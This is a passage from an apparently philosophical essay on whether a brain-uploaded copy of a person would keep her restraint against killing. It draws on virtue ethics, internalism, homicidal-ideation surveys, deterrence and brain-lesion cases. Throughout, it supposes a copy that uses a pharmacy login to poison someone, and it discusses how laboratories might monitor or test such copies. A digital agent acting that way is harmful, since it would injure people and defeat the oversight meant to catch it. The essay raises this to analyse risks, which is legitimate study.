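If Mara is like this, the argument seems to concern something she doesn't have. Her sister's relief would not count in favour of killing him, so her restraint would have nothing to outweigh or hold back.

But Mara hopes for news of a man's death, which we would hardly expect from someone whose feelings are all in order. On a strict reading of McDowell's idea that virtue requires harmonious feelings, she isn't virtuous, and what keeps her from killing might be ordinary self-control.

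That reading may be too strict, because hoping for a death is different from being inclined to cause it. Frankfurt imagines a sudden desire to kill his beloved son, which horrifies him. The desire is real, but he denies that it gives him even a weak reason to shoot. On his view, a person who has a desire must still decide whether to accept it as a candidate for satisfaction or reject it altogether. Mara's wish is different in that her brother-in-law has given her years of grounds for it, and she may well accept it as her own. She could still give it no weight when she decides what to do with the pills. The story so far doesn't settle whether she is virtuous in this respect or merely self-controlled. If she counts out the pills without feeling tempted, she is close to McDowell's virtuous person as far as killing is concerned, whatever her other failings. If she has to put the bottle down and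 leave the room, she is self-controlled.

Some philosophers doubt that the line between virtue and self-control is this sharp. Baxley, in *The price of virtue*, argues that doing the right thing can involve a real loss, and that a wise person recognises it. If so, Mara could see that his death would spare her sister years of misery and think no worse of herself. *The continence of virtue* describes virtue as self-control that has matured with practice and habit, so that the two differ in degree. On that view, a person could move from one to the other over the years, and perhaps back again.

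Even if McDowell is right about Mara, silencing could fail in a copy of her. He compares virtue to perception because the virtuous person sees situations in a distinctive way. But perception can fail selectively, as when people lose their colour vision after brain damage and can still recognise shapes. Similarly, a copy of Mara might no longer see that a man's life settles the matter, but still see that his death would help her sister.

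The copy's wish could then be exactly as strong as Mara's, but it would have begun to count as a reason for the copy. Frankfurt allows for something like this. He compares people's resistance to desires they find unacceptable to an immune response, and he accepts that the resistance can be too weak to keep them from acting on the desire.

So the silencing view requires a change to the argument's first premise. The premise should distinguish a virtuous Mara's wish from her refusal to treat that wish as a reason, rather than from a force opposing it. With that change, the argument can still succeed. The objection is a bigger problem for any plan to find her restraint by looking for signs of a struggle, because there may be no struggle.

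### Motivational internalism

Mara believes that killing her brother-in-law would be wrong. A copy with her memory and intelligence would probably believe it too, and on some views this belief would guarantee that the copy kept some of her restraint.

*Motivational internalism* is the view that sincerely judging an act wrong necessarily brings some motive not to do it. *Normative Judgments, Motivation and Evolution* explains that externalists, by contrast, think someone can genuinely judge that they ought to do something and have no motive at all to do it. Internalism has a good deal of everyday support. If a man says eating meat is a terrible wrong and then cheerfully orders a steak every night, you start to wonder whether he believes it.

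Even under the strictest internalism, however, a moral judgement guarantees only some motive, which may be too weak to prevent the act. In the brake model, the copy's wish to kill has a strength of 5 and its fear of being caught has a strength of 3. If its judgement that killing is wrong adds a motive of 1, internalism is true of the copy, but the copy still kills because its wish exceeds the combined restraint of 4.

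Externalists also have a well-known counterexample, the *amoralist*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes the amoralist as an apparently rational, strong-willed person who seems to make moral judgements but remains utterly indifferent to them. David Brink argued that internalism must be false because it rules out amoralists by definition, yet we seem able to imagine them without contradiction. Whether patients with certain brain injuries are real amoralists is a separate, empirical question.

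R. M. Hare gave the classic internalist answer. He argued that the amoralist who says killing is wrong is using the word "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean roughly "what other people call wrong", and so makes no moral judgement of their own. This may rescue internalism, but it leaves internalism unable to reassure us about a copy. A copy that said "killing him would be wrong" might be making a moral judgement or reporting what Mara used to think, and it would use the same words either way. On Hare's view, the laboratory would have to know whether the copy still had the motive before it could know whether the copy still had the judgement.

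Michael Smith defends a weaker kind of internalism in *The Moral Problem* (1994). His *practicality requirement* is that a person who judges it right to do something is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. Somebody in a deep depression may judge that she ought to visit her mother in hospital and feel no desire to go. Smith can accept that her judgement is sincere, because the depression has interfered with the usual connection between judging and wanting. Other versions include a similar condition. *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments* qualifies the claim with *ceteris paribus* ("other things being equal").

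For a damaged copy, other things are not equal. If the scan or the model had broken the connection between judging and wanting, the copy could sincerely believe that murder is wrong and feel no aversion to it. Smith's requirement would still be true and would imply that the copy was irrational, but that would not protect the brother-in-law.

Smith's theory suggests how such a copy might recover. On his account, to judge an act right is roughly to believe that you would want to do it if you were fully rational. A copy that believed this but didn't want to do the act would have beliefs and desires that fit together badly. If it still tended to resolve such conflicts, it might regain the motive. But it could also resolve the conflict by giving up the judgement, as people sometimes do when they decide that something they want can't be so bad after all.

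Smith also argues that good people are not motivated mainly by a general desire to do whatever is right. He thinks it would be a kind of fetish to help your friends only because helping them is right, instead of caring about them directly. He uses this argument against externalists, who in his view need such a general desire to explain why good people's motives usually change when their moral opinions do.

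He may be right that the general desire to do the right thing is a poor substitute for caring about people, but it could be a useful backup in a faulty copy. A copy that had lost all concern for the brother-in-law might still leave him alone because of that desire. Its restraint would then depend heavily on its opinions about what is right. The biological Mara might fail to answer a clever argument that killing him was permissible and still not be moved to do it, because she would recoil from the act. The copy would need a better argument to hold it back.

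Internalism rules out only a copy that sincerely judges killing wrong and otherwise works normally, but has no motive at all against killing. Philosophers still dispute whether even that copy is impossible. The milder internalism suggests a useful test, since a copy with a broken connection between judging and wanting might also fail to act on its other judgements. For example, it might agree that it should answer an urgent message and then not answer it. If externalists are right, though, a copy could pass this test by reliably answering its messages and still not care whether people live or die.

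### The disunity of morality

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong denies that moral judgements share any one feature that makes them moral. In *The Disunity of Morality* (2017), he compares morality with memory, which philosophers and psychologists once thought of as a single thing. They now distinguish between remembering that a bat is a mammal, remembering the occasion when you saw one, and remembering how to ride a bike.

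In *Is moral phenomenology unified?*, Sinnott-Armstrong makes a similar case about how moral judgement feels. He argues that the experience differs between harm, hierarchy, reciprocity and impurity, and even between different relations to harm, and that descriptions meant to cover all these experiences tend to fail. One suggestion is that people feel every moral obligation as a demand, based on a sense of what is fitting. He replies that such proposals either leave out some obligations or are so broad that they capture nothing special about morality.

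Neuroscientists have reached a similar conclusion about the brain. In *Where in the brain is morality?*, Young and Dungan (2011) answer "everywhere and maybe nowhere". Moral thinking uses processes from all over the brain that also serve other purposes, and researchers haven't found any system that supports moral thinking alone. In *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Moral Judgment and Decision-Making*, Greene and Young (2020) call this a paradox, because the "moral brain" could end up including the entire brain.

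If they are right, Mara has no single moral centre that copying could leave out or an editor could weaken, so it makes little sense to ask whether a copy would keep her morality.

This is a good objection to a crude version of the argument, but memory is a poor example to use against the careful version. The patient H.M. could lose one kind of memory and keep another because memory is not a single thing. If the same is true of morality, a copy could keep its sense of fairness, its respect for authority and its disgust but lose its aversion to causing harm, and so might have no objection to killing someone.

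Losing a mental process could weaken moral restraint even if that process also serves other purposes, though the findings about shared processes suggest that the loss would have side effects. Two of the shared processes that Young and Dungan discuss are emotion and the ability to work out what other people are thinking. A copy with blunted emotions might also choose its friends badly. A copy that couldn't work out what others were thinking might not understand that it was hurting anyone, but it would also be bad at plotting, since poisoning someone without being caught requires predicting what people will do. The worrying losses are therefore those of processes that restraint needs but planning doesn't, and there may not be many such processes.

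Quigley (2015) argues against the disunity view in *Moral psychology and the unity of morality*. He thinks that norms about loyalty, authority and purity matter morally only because they tend to promote welfare, and especially to prevent harm, and that all moral agents are at least implicitly committed to this. There is also some evidence that moral thinking is distinctive in the brain. *Moral reasoning displays characteristic patterns in the brain*, a UC Santa Barbara news report, describes activity that is characteristic of moral reasoning and varies between kinds of wrong, though such a pattern needn't have its own part of the brain.

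The disagreement matters for testing a copy. If Quigley is right that people's other moral attitudes draw on their concern about harm, a copy that had lost this concern might eventually become careless about promises and loyalties too, and testers could take that as a warning. But his argument is about what makes those norms matter, and people may go on following a norm after they have stopped caring about its point. On Sinnott-Armstrong's view there is even less reason to expect a warning, and a laboratory could find the copy honest, fair and loyal while learning almost nothing about whether it would kill.

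Aversion to causing harm may have several parts. Researchers have found some differences in brain activity between judging direct and indirect harms, and between judging intended and unintended ones. When Mara counted out the pills, she had them in her hand and her brother-in-law was ill in the next room. Her copy would only have to change one number in a pharmacy's records. The copy might keep all of her horror at poisoning a man in front of her and still feel very little about changing the number.

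## Why people who wish someone dead do not act on the wish

Mara's hope to hear that her brother-in-law has died is fairly ordinary. In several surveys, most people admit to having imagined killing someone, but almost none of them ever kill anyone. A copy might lose whatever stops them, which in some cases may only be fear of prison.

### How common the wish is

The psychologists Douglas Kenrick and Virgil Sheets asked undergraduates at Arizona State University whether they had ever fantasized about killing someone. According to the psychologist Julia Shaw, 73% of the men and 66% of the women said yes. The results surprised the researchers, so they ran a second study and got 79% and 58%. They published both studies in 1993.

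The evolutionary psychologist David Buss later found even higher figures. *Human nature, mating motives may lead to murder, book theorizes* (UT Austin News, 2005) reports that 91% of men and 84% of women in his research had fantasized at least once about committing murder. This press release gives his sample as 5,000 people, 375 of them murderers, but the text of his book on the bookseller Powell's site gives "more than four thousand".

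These are lifetime figures, so a single fantasy at any age counts. Researchers in Zurich instead asked 1,465 young people about the past 30 days. The University of Cambridge, where lead researcher Manuel Eisner works, reports that about 25% of boys and 13% of girls aged 17 had fantasised in that period about killing someone they knew. By age 20, this had dropped to 14% and 5.5%. *Childhood Risk Factors for Violent Ideations in Late Adolescence and Early Adulthood* (Eisner, Ribeaud and colleagues, 2025) followed the same cohort to age 24 and found that violent thoughts kept declining in men but levelled off in women. The questionnaire has 12 items, three about killing and the rest about injuring or humiliating someone.

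Mara's wish also has a typical cause. Eisner and his co-workers found that violent fantasies were much more common among people who had been bullied or otherwise mistreated, while money troubles and parents' separation made no significant difference. For 17-year-old boys, the probability of having had a violent fantasy in the last month was 56% among those who had suffered no mistreatment in the past year and 97% among those who reported ten kinds.

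These findings all rely on self-reports. Some respondents will hide or forget such thoughts, and others will tick "yes" as a joke. Joke answers distort the results most when few people would truthfully answer "yes". Su, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Is involvement in school bullying associated with increased risk of murderous ideation*, surveyed 5,726 Chinese students aged 12 to 18 about the previous six months. They found that 9.9% reported thoughts of murder and 0.6% reported an attempt. If the second figure were accurate, 600 in every 100,000 students would have attempted murder within six months, which is hard to believe.

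Even with generous allowances for error, the gap between wish and act is enormous. *Refractory Homicidal Ideation in a Young Adult Male*, a psychiatric case report, cites a global rate of 6.1 murders per 100,000 people in 2022. The lowest of the Zurich figures, the 5.5% of 20-year-old women, comes to 5,500 per 100,000 in a single month, or about 900 times as many. (Comparing a month of thoughts with a year of murders makes the gap look smaller than it is, and so does comparing peaceful Zurich with the whole world. Older people may have fewer such thoughts, which works the other way.)

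The gap between imagining a murder and committing one is also wider for women than for men. Women in Buss's research were nearly as likely as men to have imagined a murder, yet 87% of killers are men. In Su and colleagues' study, 12.2% of boys and 7.7% of girls reported thoughts of murder, but 1.0% of boys and 0.1% of girls reported an attempt. Women's fantasies may be less frequent or less intense, so this doesn't prove that women have more restraint. But it suggests that whether someone has ever had the thought is a poor guide to whether they will act.

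### Why a fantasy is not yet an intention

Someone who intends to do something has settled on doing it. The philosopher Michael Bratman pointed out that people who intend something start working out how to do it and rule out plans that would get in the way. Mara has imagined the phone call many times, but she has never chosen a day. *Psychometric properties of an Arabic translation of the long (12 items)*, a psychology paper on a questionnaire about violent thoughts, similarly distinguishes such thoughts from threats and from plans to commit an aggressive act.

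Among the students Su and colleagues surveyed, 9.9% reported thoughts of murder, 2.8% a plan, 1.3% some preparation and 0.6% an attempt. If everyone who reported a later step had also reported the earlier ones, about 72% of the students with such thoughts never made a plan, and a little over half of those remaining stopped at each later step. That most stopped before making a plan fits the exclusion model slightly better than the idea that people prepare to kill and stop themselves at the last moment. However, a brake could also work early, and the figures for the last steps are the least reliable.

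Duntley and Buss (2011) argue in *Homicide Adaptations* that evolution gave people mechanisms for killing, and that homicidal fantasies are among them. Fantasizing focuses a person's attention, lets them rehearse the killing and work out its consequences, and may motivate them to act. If they are right, the exclusion model looks worse, because Mara has been considering killing all along and refrains because she keeps concluding that it would leave her worse off. But they have to explain why a mechanism for killing so rarely leads to any. Working out the consequences might explain it, since murder would leave most people in most disputes much worse off. People can also imagine a death without rehearsing a killing, as when someone daydreams about the boss being hit by a bus.

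Buss also found that the reason people most often gave for not carrying out a homicidal fantasy was fear of being caught and spending their lives in prison. When he asked how likely they would be to act on it if they could get away with it, the men's estimates quadrupled. These answers are hard to reconcile with the view that decency is what holds decent people back.

This is evidence that fear, rather than moral restraint, accounts for some of the gap, but probably less than it seems. The press release gives no starting figure. If it were half a percent, a fourfold increase would bring it to two percent, and nearly everyone would still refrain. People are also bad at explaining why they don't do things they have never seriously considered. Someone asked why they haven't killed a person they dislike might well mention prison, because it comes to mind first and "because I'm good" sounds pompous.

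People may also have an inborn reluctance to kill one another. The ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt believed they do, and *A Vindication of Eibl-Eibesfeldt's Concept of Tötungshemmungen (Conspecific Killing Inhibitions)* (van der Dennen, 2011) reviews the literature for and against these "killing inhibitions". Such a reluctance would be the purest example of the brake model. The most famous evidence for it is S. L. A. Marshall's claim, in *Men Against Fire* (1947), that at most about a quarter of American infantrymen in the Second World War fired their weapons in combat. Historians have since found little sign that Marshall collected the data to support this claim, and soldiers under fire may also fail to shoot because they are protecting themselves.

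### Will and grace

Researchers can't give people in a brain scanner a real chance to commit murder, so they give them a chance to cheat instead. *Patterns of Neural Activity Associated with Honest and Dishonest Moral Decisions* (Greene and Paxton, 2009) tested two explanations of why honest people don't cheat. The *will* hypothesis is that they are tempted and resist by effort. The *grace* hypothesis is that they feel too little temptation, if any, to need to resist it.

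Greene and Paxton had 35 people predict coin flips for money in a brain scanner, under the pretext of studying whether anyone can foresee the future. In some rounds, participants recorded their prediction before the flip. In others, they kept it to themselves and reported afterwards whether they had been right, so they could lie. The researchers could not detect any single lie, but the coins were fair, so people who claimed to be right far more than half the time were almost certainly cheating. The researchers used these totals to identify an honest group and a dishonest group.

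They then looked at parts of the prefrontal cortex that become more active when people override an impulse. When honest people admitted losing although they could have lied, they showed no more activity there than when they had no chance to lie, and they weren't slower to answer. The dishonest group did show extra activity, both when they cheated and when they passed up the chance.

So the honest people seemed to have grace, which is evidence against the brake model in their case. The result doesn't show which of the other two models is right, because someone who weighs five dollars against being a liar and finds the choice obvious would probably look much the same in a scanner as someone who never thinks of lying. The cheats who sometimes told the truth do look like people applying a brake. The experiment was small, and failing to detect effort in a few brains is weaker evidence than detecting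 it would be.

Speer and colleagues (2020) reported a more complicated result in *Cognitive control increases honesty in cheaters but cheating in those who are honest*. They showed 40 people pairs of images, told them that each pair contained three differences, and paid them for each pair in which they claimed to have found all three. Many pairs contained only one or two, so claiming to have found three in those pairs was a lie. The researchers could therefore identify individual lies instead of inferring them from an improbably high total.

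Control regions were more active when people who cheated a lot were honest and when people who were mostly honest cheated. People who cheated more also responded more strongly to the money in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, while honest people relied more on regions involved in thinking about oneself. Speer and colleagues concluded that self-control helps people override their default, whether that is to cheat or to be honest. The default depends on how much they want the money and how much they care about seeing themselves as honest.

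This supports the valuation model and is evidence against the idea that conscience and self-control are the same thing. It is also weak evidence against the exclusion model, at least for petty cheating, because mostly honest people sometimes cheated and so must have considered it.

If Mara refrains from killing out of habit rather than self-control, a copy of her with poor self-control would be rude and often late but no more likely to poison anyone. Extra self-control might even be the greater risk. If a company improved the copy's ability to override its habits so that it could work through the night, the copy might also become better at overriding the habit of not harming Mara's brother-in-law. That would matter only if the copy had a reason to harm him, and Mara's long grievance could be one.

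Still, cheating for money is a weak stand-in for killing. Most people have told a profitable lie at some point, and a few dollars are worth only a moment's thought. Someone who wants a man dead has usually been provoked for years, and a murdered man can't be compensated. People also don't have to be especially good to refrain from murder, since most of the cheats in these experiments presumably refrained from it too. A person may have grace about murder and need willpower about money, or even the reverse if the grievance is bad enough.

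### People with good self-control report fewer temptations

Studies outside the laboratory also suggest that strenuous resistance to temptation is rare. In *Everyday Temptations*, Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues (2012) gave 205 adults in Germany devices that prompted them several times a day for a week to report their current desires. People with good self-control reported less conflict between their desires and their goals, and less resistance to their desires. In *What's So Great About Self-Control?*, Milyavskaya and Inzlicht (2017) followed 159 students through a term and found that those who experienced fewer temptations made more progress towards their goals, while effortful resistance made little difference.

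The Zurich data contain a hint that violent thoughts follow a similar pattern. Boys who rated their own self-control as low at the age of 11 had more violent thoughts between 17 and 24. On a simple brake model, self-control should affect whether people act on such thoughts and have no influence on whether they have them. But once Eisner and colleagues took account of how aggressive the boys already were at 11, the link was no longer statistically significant. (For girls it was the other way round, with a link that appeared only after the adjustment.)

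These findings favour the valuation and exclusion models over the brake model. Another, more practical explanation is that sensible people avoid temptation. A man who knows he drinks too much takes the route home that doesn't pass the pub. Mara may have done something like this for years by visiting her sister when her brother-in-law is at work and leaving the room when he starts shouting.

Mara's copy can't leave the room. The laboratory decides what the copy sees and whom it talks to, and in this case has given it a login for his pharmacy. If part of Mara's restraint lies in how she arranges her life, a copy could inherit all of her brain and still lose that part because its circumstances have changed.

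### The ring of Gyges

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells the story of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible. He uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon then asks us to imagine two such rings, one for a just man and one for an unjust man. He suggests both men would behave the same way, since people are just only because they can't get away with injustice.

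In September 1944 the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the Danish police, and an improvised watch force took their place for the rest of the war. The criminologist Johannes Andenaes reported that robberies rose steeply, while fraud and embezzlement, where the victim usually knows whom to accuse, rose much less. Fear of being caught had evidently been restraining some people, though a few robbers could have committed many of the robberies, and other wartime conditions may have contributed to the rise. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review of evidence from more ordinary circumstances, Daniel Nagin concludes that the likelihood of being caught deters people much more effectively than the harshness of the punishment.

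A copy could be hard to punish because it might have backups, and a life sentence means little to software that can be paused. If Nagin's conclusion carries over to copies, threatening to delete Mara's copy would do little good unless the copy also expected someone to check the pharmacy's records. But the laboratory can log every keystroke, and perhaps every thought if it learns to interpret them. The copy may therefore never be unobserved in the way Mara can be when she is alone with a bottle of pills, while the laboratory could act without the copy seeing it.

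Being unseen doesn't reliably make people behave worse. Johnson and Downing (1979), in *Deindividuation and Valence of Cues*, dressed women in either robes resembling those of the Ku Klux Klan or nurses' uniforms, and let them choose how strong an electric shock a stranger would get. (The shocks were fake.) Among the women dressed as nurses, those who were anonymous chose milder shocks than those who could be identified. Postmes and Spears (1998) reviewed 60 studies in *Deindividuation and Antinormative Behavior* and found that anonymity made people follow the norms of their situation more than it released antisocial impulses. On this evidence, how Mara's copy behaved would depend a good deal on whether it spent its days with kind people or ruthless ones.

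Smaller cues have proved less reliable. *Cues of Being Watched Enhance Cooperation in a Real-World Setting* (Bateson, Nettle and Roberts, 2006) reported that people in a university coffee room put nearly three times as much money in an honesty box when the picture above it showed eyes instead of flowers. *Artificial Surveillance Cues Do Not Increase Generosity* (Northover and colleagues, 2017) pooled later experiments and found no overall effect on giving. In another well-known experiment, trying to recall the Ten Commandments reduced cheating, but many laboratories repeated it together in 2018 and did not find the effect. A copy is therefore unlikely to start behaving badly just because its surroundings lack faces or religious reminders.

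### If the victims might not be real

A copy that lives in a simulation, or that has often gone through simulated tests, might reasonably wonder whether its brother-in-law is real. People kill one another in video games without qualms because nobody gets hurt, and the copy might come to think of the pharmacy login as another game.

Some evidence suggests that people keep some restraint even when they know that no one will be hurt. In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, Slater and colleagues (2006) asked people to give electric shocks to a computer-generated woman whenever she answered a question wrongly. Although they knew she wasn't real, those who could see and hear her protest became distressed, and several stopped early. Those who communicated with her only by text all continued to the end. Cushman and colleagues (2012) found in *Simulating Murder* that people's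 blood vessels constricted when they pretended to hurt an experimenter, for example by firing a fake gun at him, although they knew it was harmless.

These reactions seem to depend on how the victim appears more than on what the person believes about him. A copy that met its brother-in-law face to face in a convincing virtual kitchen might therefore recoil from hurting him even if it doubted that he was real. A copy that knew him only as a row in a database might not recoil even if it was sure that he was. (Whether the copy needs blood vessels for this is a question about bodily signals.)

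Virtual reality can also lower people's resistance to harming someone. *Virtual Morality* (Francis et al., 2016) put people on a virtual footbridge where they could push a man to his death to save several others, and more of them pushed him than judged it acceptable when they only read about the case. This may show what people would really do, or they may have pushed him because they knew nobody would die. *Does Playing Violent Video Games Cause Aggression?* (Kühn et al., 2019) found no increase in aggression among adults who played *Grand Theft Auto V* regularly for two months. But the players went back to the real world every day, and a fast copy might spend subjective years in a simulated one.

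Doubt also affects the wish. Take the earlier numbers for the valuation model, on which killing him is worth 5 − 0.8 × 10 = −3 to Mara and 3 of the 5 points are relief on her sister's behalf. Let the other 2 be the satisfaction of revenge. If the copy thinks there is a probability p that these people are real, both the harm and the sister's relief shrink with p, but the satisfaction might not. Killing him is then worth

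2 + 3p − 0.8 × 10p = 2 − 5p,

which is positive only if p is below 0.4. If the copy wanted him dead purely for its sister's sake, the value would be 5p − 8p = −3p, and no amount of doubt would give it a reason to kill him. A copy that cares mainly about its sister is therefore fairly safe from this kind of scepticism, and one that enjoys the thought of his death is not. On the exclusion model, doubt might be more dangerous, because deciding that something is only a game is a familiar way for killing to become an option.

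### Originals with little restraint to lose

So far, the example of a person being scanned has been Mara. Some volunteers would have much less restraint than she does, so their copies would have less to lose. Writers on AI safety have worried that callous people would be the most eager to be uploaded.

Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021), in *The dark path to eternal life*, looked for evidence of this in a survey of 1,007 English-speaking adults. Participants filled in questionnaires about their personality and moral views, then read a story about a scientist who injects himself with tiny robots. The robots replace his neurons one by one and copy his brain to a computer, where he wakes up as his body falls to the floor. Participants then rated statements such as "The scientist acted in a morally correct fashion".

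Before collecting the data, the researchers registered a prediction that people with more psychopathic traits would approve more. The link was weak and disappeared when they adjusted the statistical model. They then tried Machiavellianism, a tendency towards calculated, manipulative self-interest, and found a more robust link. The preregistration did not cover this result, which the body of the paper describes as exploratory. The researchers suggest, plausibly, that psychopathic people are too impulsive to care about a technology that might bring them power in the long run.

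The link is also small. The simple correlation between Machiavellianism and approval was 0.18, so one accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other. Disgust about sex was a better predictor, at −0.32. If both Machiavellianism and approval followed a bell curve, the 1% of people who approved most strongly would on average be only about as Machiavellian as someone at the 68th percentile. People can also approve of a fictional scientist without wanting to be uploaded themselves. Who gets uploaded first may depend much more on who can pay, or on whom a company wants to employ, than on a correlation this small.

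*Uploading Brain into Computer* proposes dealing with the problem by choosing the first person to be uploaded carefully, much as NASA chose its first astronauts. The researchers would advertise worldwide for volunteers and reject anyone with a brain injury, a conviction for violence or one of several psychiatric diagnoses, including antisocial and narcissistic personality disorders. The remaining applicants would take personality tests, made "a bit long and tedious" to put off the half-hearted. Finalists would then live with one another and the research team for as long as the budget allowed, so that the team could see what they were really like. The ideal candidate would be friendly, charitable and averse to conflict.

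Screening of this kind would probably exclude some dangerous people, and skipping it would be reckless. But tedious tests also favour the people who most want to be uploaded, and a patient manipulator could stay charming through a year of living with researchers. Glaucon would have pointed out that the finalists know they are being watched. The researchers also could not reject everyone who had ever imagined killing somebody. If Kenrick and Sheets are right, that would exclude most applicants, and it would be hard to tell the honest innocents who remained from the liars.

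The proposal also includes a list of ten basic human values from psychological research. One of them, conformity, means restraining impulses that are likely to upset or harm others and to violate social expectations. It is the only value on the list defined as restraint, and it isn't among those the proposal recommends selecting for. Those are benevolence, concern for everyone's welfare, achievement, independence and a taste for novelty, chosen partly because the last three tend to go with happiness. Benevolence is probably a better choice than conformity for a copy that may have no neighbours to conform to. A taste for novelty seems less wise, because the copy will soon be finding out what it can do without being punished.

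## Brain injury, dementia and psychopathy

A laboratory might screen volunteers and choose someone kind and even-tempered, but that wouldn't help if the copying removed whatever made her safe. Nobody has a faulty copy to study, so the closest comparison is a person with a damaged brain. Neurologists have described some patients who behaved well for decades before an injury and badly after it. Callous or irresponsible conduct that begins this way is called *acquired sociopathy*.

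### A man who passed the tests

Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio used the term in 1985 for a patient they called EVR. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) describes him as prudent and responsible at home and at work until he was 35, when surgeons removed a brain tumour. The operation damaged both sides of his *ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. He became too unreliable to keep a job, went bankrupt in an ill-advised business, divorced after a long marriage, had a brief relationship with a disreputable partner and ended up living with his parents. Yet he did as well as other people or better on nearly every standard test of language, intelligence and attention.

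EVR also knew how people ought to behave. In 1991, Jeffrey Saver and Damasio gave him social and moral problems to solve. He thought of plenty of solutions, foresaw their consequences and reasoned about moral dilemmas like a mature adult. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio recalls that a patient he calls Elliot, usually taken to be the same man, listed many sensible responses and then said he still wouldn't know what to do.

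This is good evidence that a person can keep moral knowledge and lose the ability to live by it, but much weaker evidence that a person can lose moral restraint and keep everything else. EVR mostly harmed himself, and he could spend hours deciding where to have dinner. "Sociopathy" seems a harsh word for that. A copy of Mara with EVR's injury might well leave the pharmacy login unused because it was stuck on a trivial decision.

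Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow described a more alarming patient in 2003. A 40-year-old schoolteacher in Virginia began collecting child pornography and made sexual advances to his young stepdaughter. He had long been interested in pornography but reported no earlier attraction to children. A court convicted him and offered him treatment instead of prison, but the programme expelled him for propositioning staff and other patients. The night before his sentencing he went to hospital with a headache, and a scan showed a large tumour in the right orbitofrontal region, just above the eyes. Surgeons removed it and the urges went away. Within about a year the headaches returned and he was secretly collecting pornography again. The tumour had grown back, and after a second operation the behaviour stopped.

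The man's behaviour came and went with the tumour, so the link is unlikely to be a coincidence. He told his doctors that he had known his conduct was wrong, and he had tried to hide it, so he still had some fear of being caught, but neither the knowledge nor the fear was enough to stop him.

It is harder to say what the tumour changed. If he had always been attracted to children and had always held back, he would fit the brake model almost perfectly. He said the attraction was new, although he had obvious reasons to say so. The tumour may have produced the desire as well as weakening the restraint. It also did other damage, since he walked unsteadily, had trouble copying simple drawings and seemed unconcerned when he wet himself.

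Phineas Gage, the railway foreman who survived an iron rod through his head in 1848, is the most famous case and one of the least reliable. Nobody kept his brain, so *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M* reconstructs from his skull which connections the rod would have cut. The historian Malcolm Macmillan notes that most of what we know about Gage's changed character comes from a few hundred words by his doctor. Gage later drove coaches in Chile for several years, which is hard to reconcile with the popular story that he could no longer control himself.

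### Damage in infancy

EVR had 35 years to learn right from wrong before his operation. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues at the University of Iowa described two young adults who had had almost no time to do so before their brain injuries. A vehicle ran over one when she was 15 months old, and surgeons removed a tumour from the other's right frontal lobe when he was three months old. Both had normal intelligence and grew up in stable, middle-class homes with well-behaved siblings.

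The girl seemed to recover within days, but by age three she barely responded to punishment. At 14 she entered the first of several treatment centres. She stole from her family and from shops, lied constantly, abused people verbally and physically, and was later dangerously insensitive to her baby's needs. The boy was mostly listless, but as he got older he ran up debts, stole clumsily, threatened people and sometimes assaulted them, and like the girl he never showed guilt.

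Unlike EVR, both also reasoned badly about morality. Faced with moral dilemmas, they thought mainly about how to avoid punishment, as a 10-year-old might. The researchers had also studied more than 25 people whose prefrontal damage came in adulthood. Those patients generally didn't steal or attack anyone, and they harmed themselves more often than they harmed others.

Two patients is a very small sample, and one of them had damage only on the right. But Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues found a similar contrast in *Arrested development* (2014). They asked people about simple situations in which someone could gain by breaking a moral rule or hurting somebody. Patients with ventromedial damage from early in life were unusually willing to approve of these selfish acts, while patients whose damage came in adulthood rejected them about as often as healthy people did.

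The most likely explanation is that a child needs this part of the brain to acquire moral knowledge, but an adult can keep that knowledge without it. Other parts of the brain don't seem to compensate easily for its loss. Anderson and colleagues noted that children who lose the whole left side of the cortex at a similar age, including the usual language areas, tend to have milder problems with language than these two had with their conduct.

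The contrast also bears on whether Mara still needs the innate drives through which she first learned to care about people. The adult patients are some evidence that people need these drives only while they are learning to be good, since the patients lost much of their compassion and guilt but most still didn't become thieves. But the evidence is indirect, because their damage was to the prefrontal cortex, which Byrnes counts as part of the learning subsystem. They kept their hypothalamus and brainstem, so their cases can't show what happens to an adult who loses the drives themselves.

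A fault in copying Mara would be more like a brain injury in adulthood than one in infancy, because her moral education would already be in the brain that the laboratory scanned. The copy could probably explain very well why poisoning is wrong. A laboratory that checked the copy's restraint by interviewing it would be using the kind of test that EVR passed.

### Judging a killing and deciding on one

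Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and colleagues (2007) looked for subtler changes in moral judgement. They gave 50 short scenarios to six patients whose ventromedial prefrontal cortex had been damaged on both sides in adulthood, 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people. In 13 of the scenarios, a person could save several lives only by doing something horrible, such as smothering a baby whose crying would betray a group in hiding. The six patients approved of these acts considerably more often than either comparison group. They disapproved like everyone else in other scenarios where the harm was merely convenient, such as a parent abandoning a baby to avoid caring for it.

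Mara's case falls between these two kinds. Killing her brother-in-law for revenge would be selfish, so these patients would presumably reject it. But his death would spare her sister years of misery, so a copy with this damage might come to see poisoning him as a sad necessity, like smothering the baby.

*Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* similarly reports that such patients approve of harming someone without first showing the slight rise in skin conductance, caused by sweating, that signals emotion in healthy people. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* adds that they judge acts mainly by their outcomes and neglect the person's intentions. A copy with the same impairment might think a failed attempt to poison someone was not so bad.

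McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found the opposite effect in people who, like H.M., had damage to the hippocampus. These patients were less likely than healthy people to approve of sacrificing one person to save others, and became more emotional while deciding. So the effect of brain damage on people's willingness to sacrifice someone depends on where the damage is.

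*The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that people in such studies only answer questions and make no real decisions, and that the same kind of patient behaves quite differently when real money is involved. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Patients with ventromedial damage reject unfair offers more often than other people, giving up money to punish a stranger for being greedy, which they would not do if their injury had merely made them cool and calculating.

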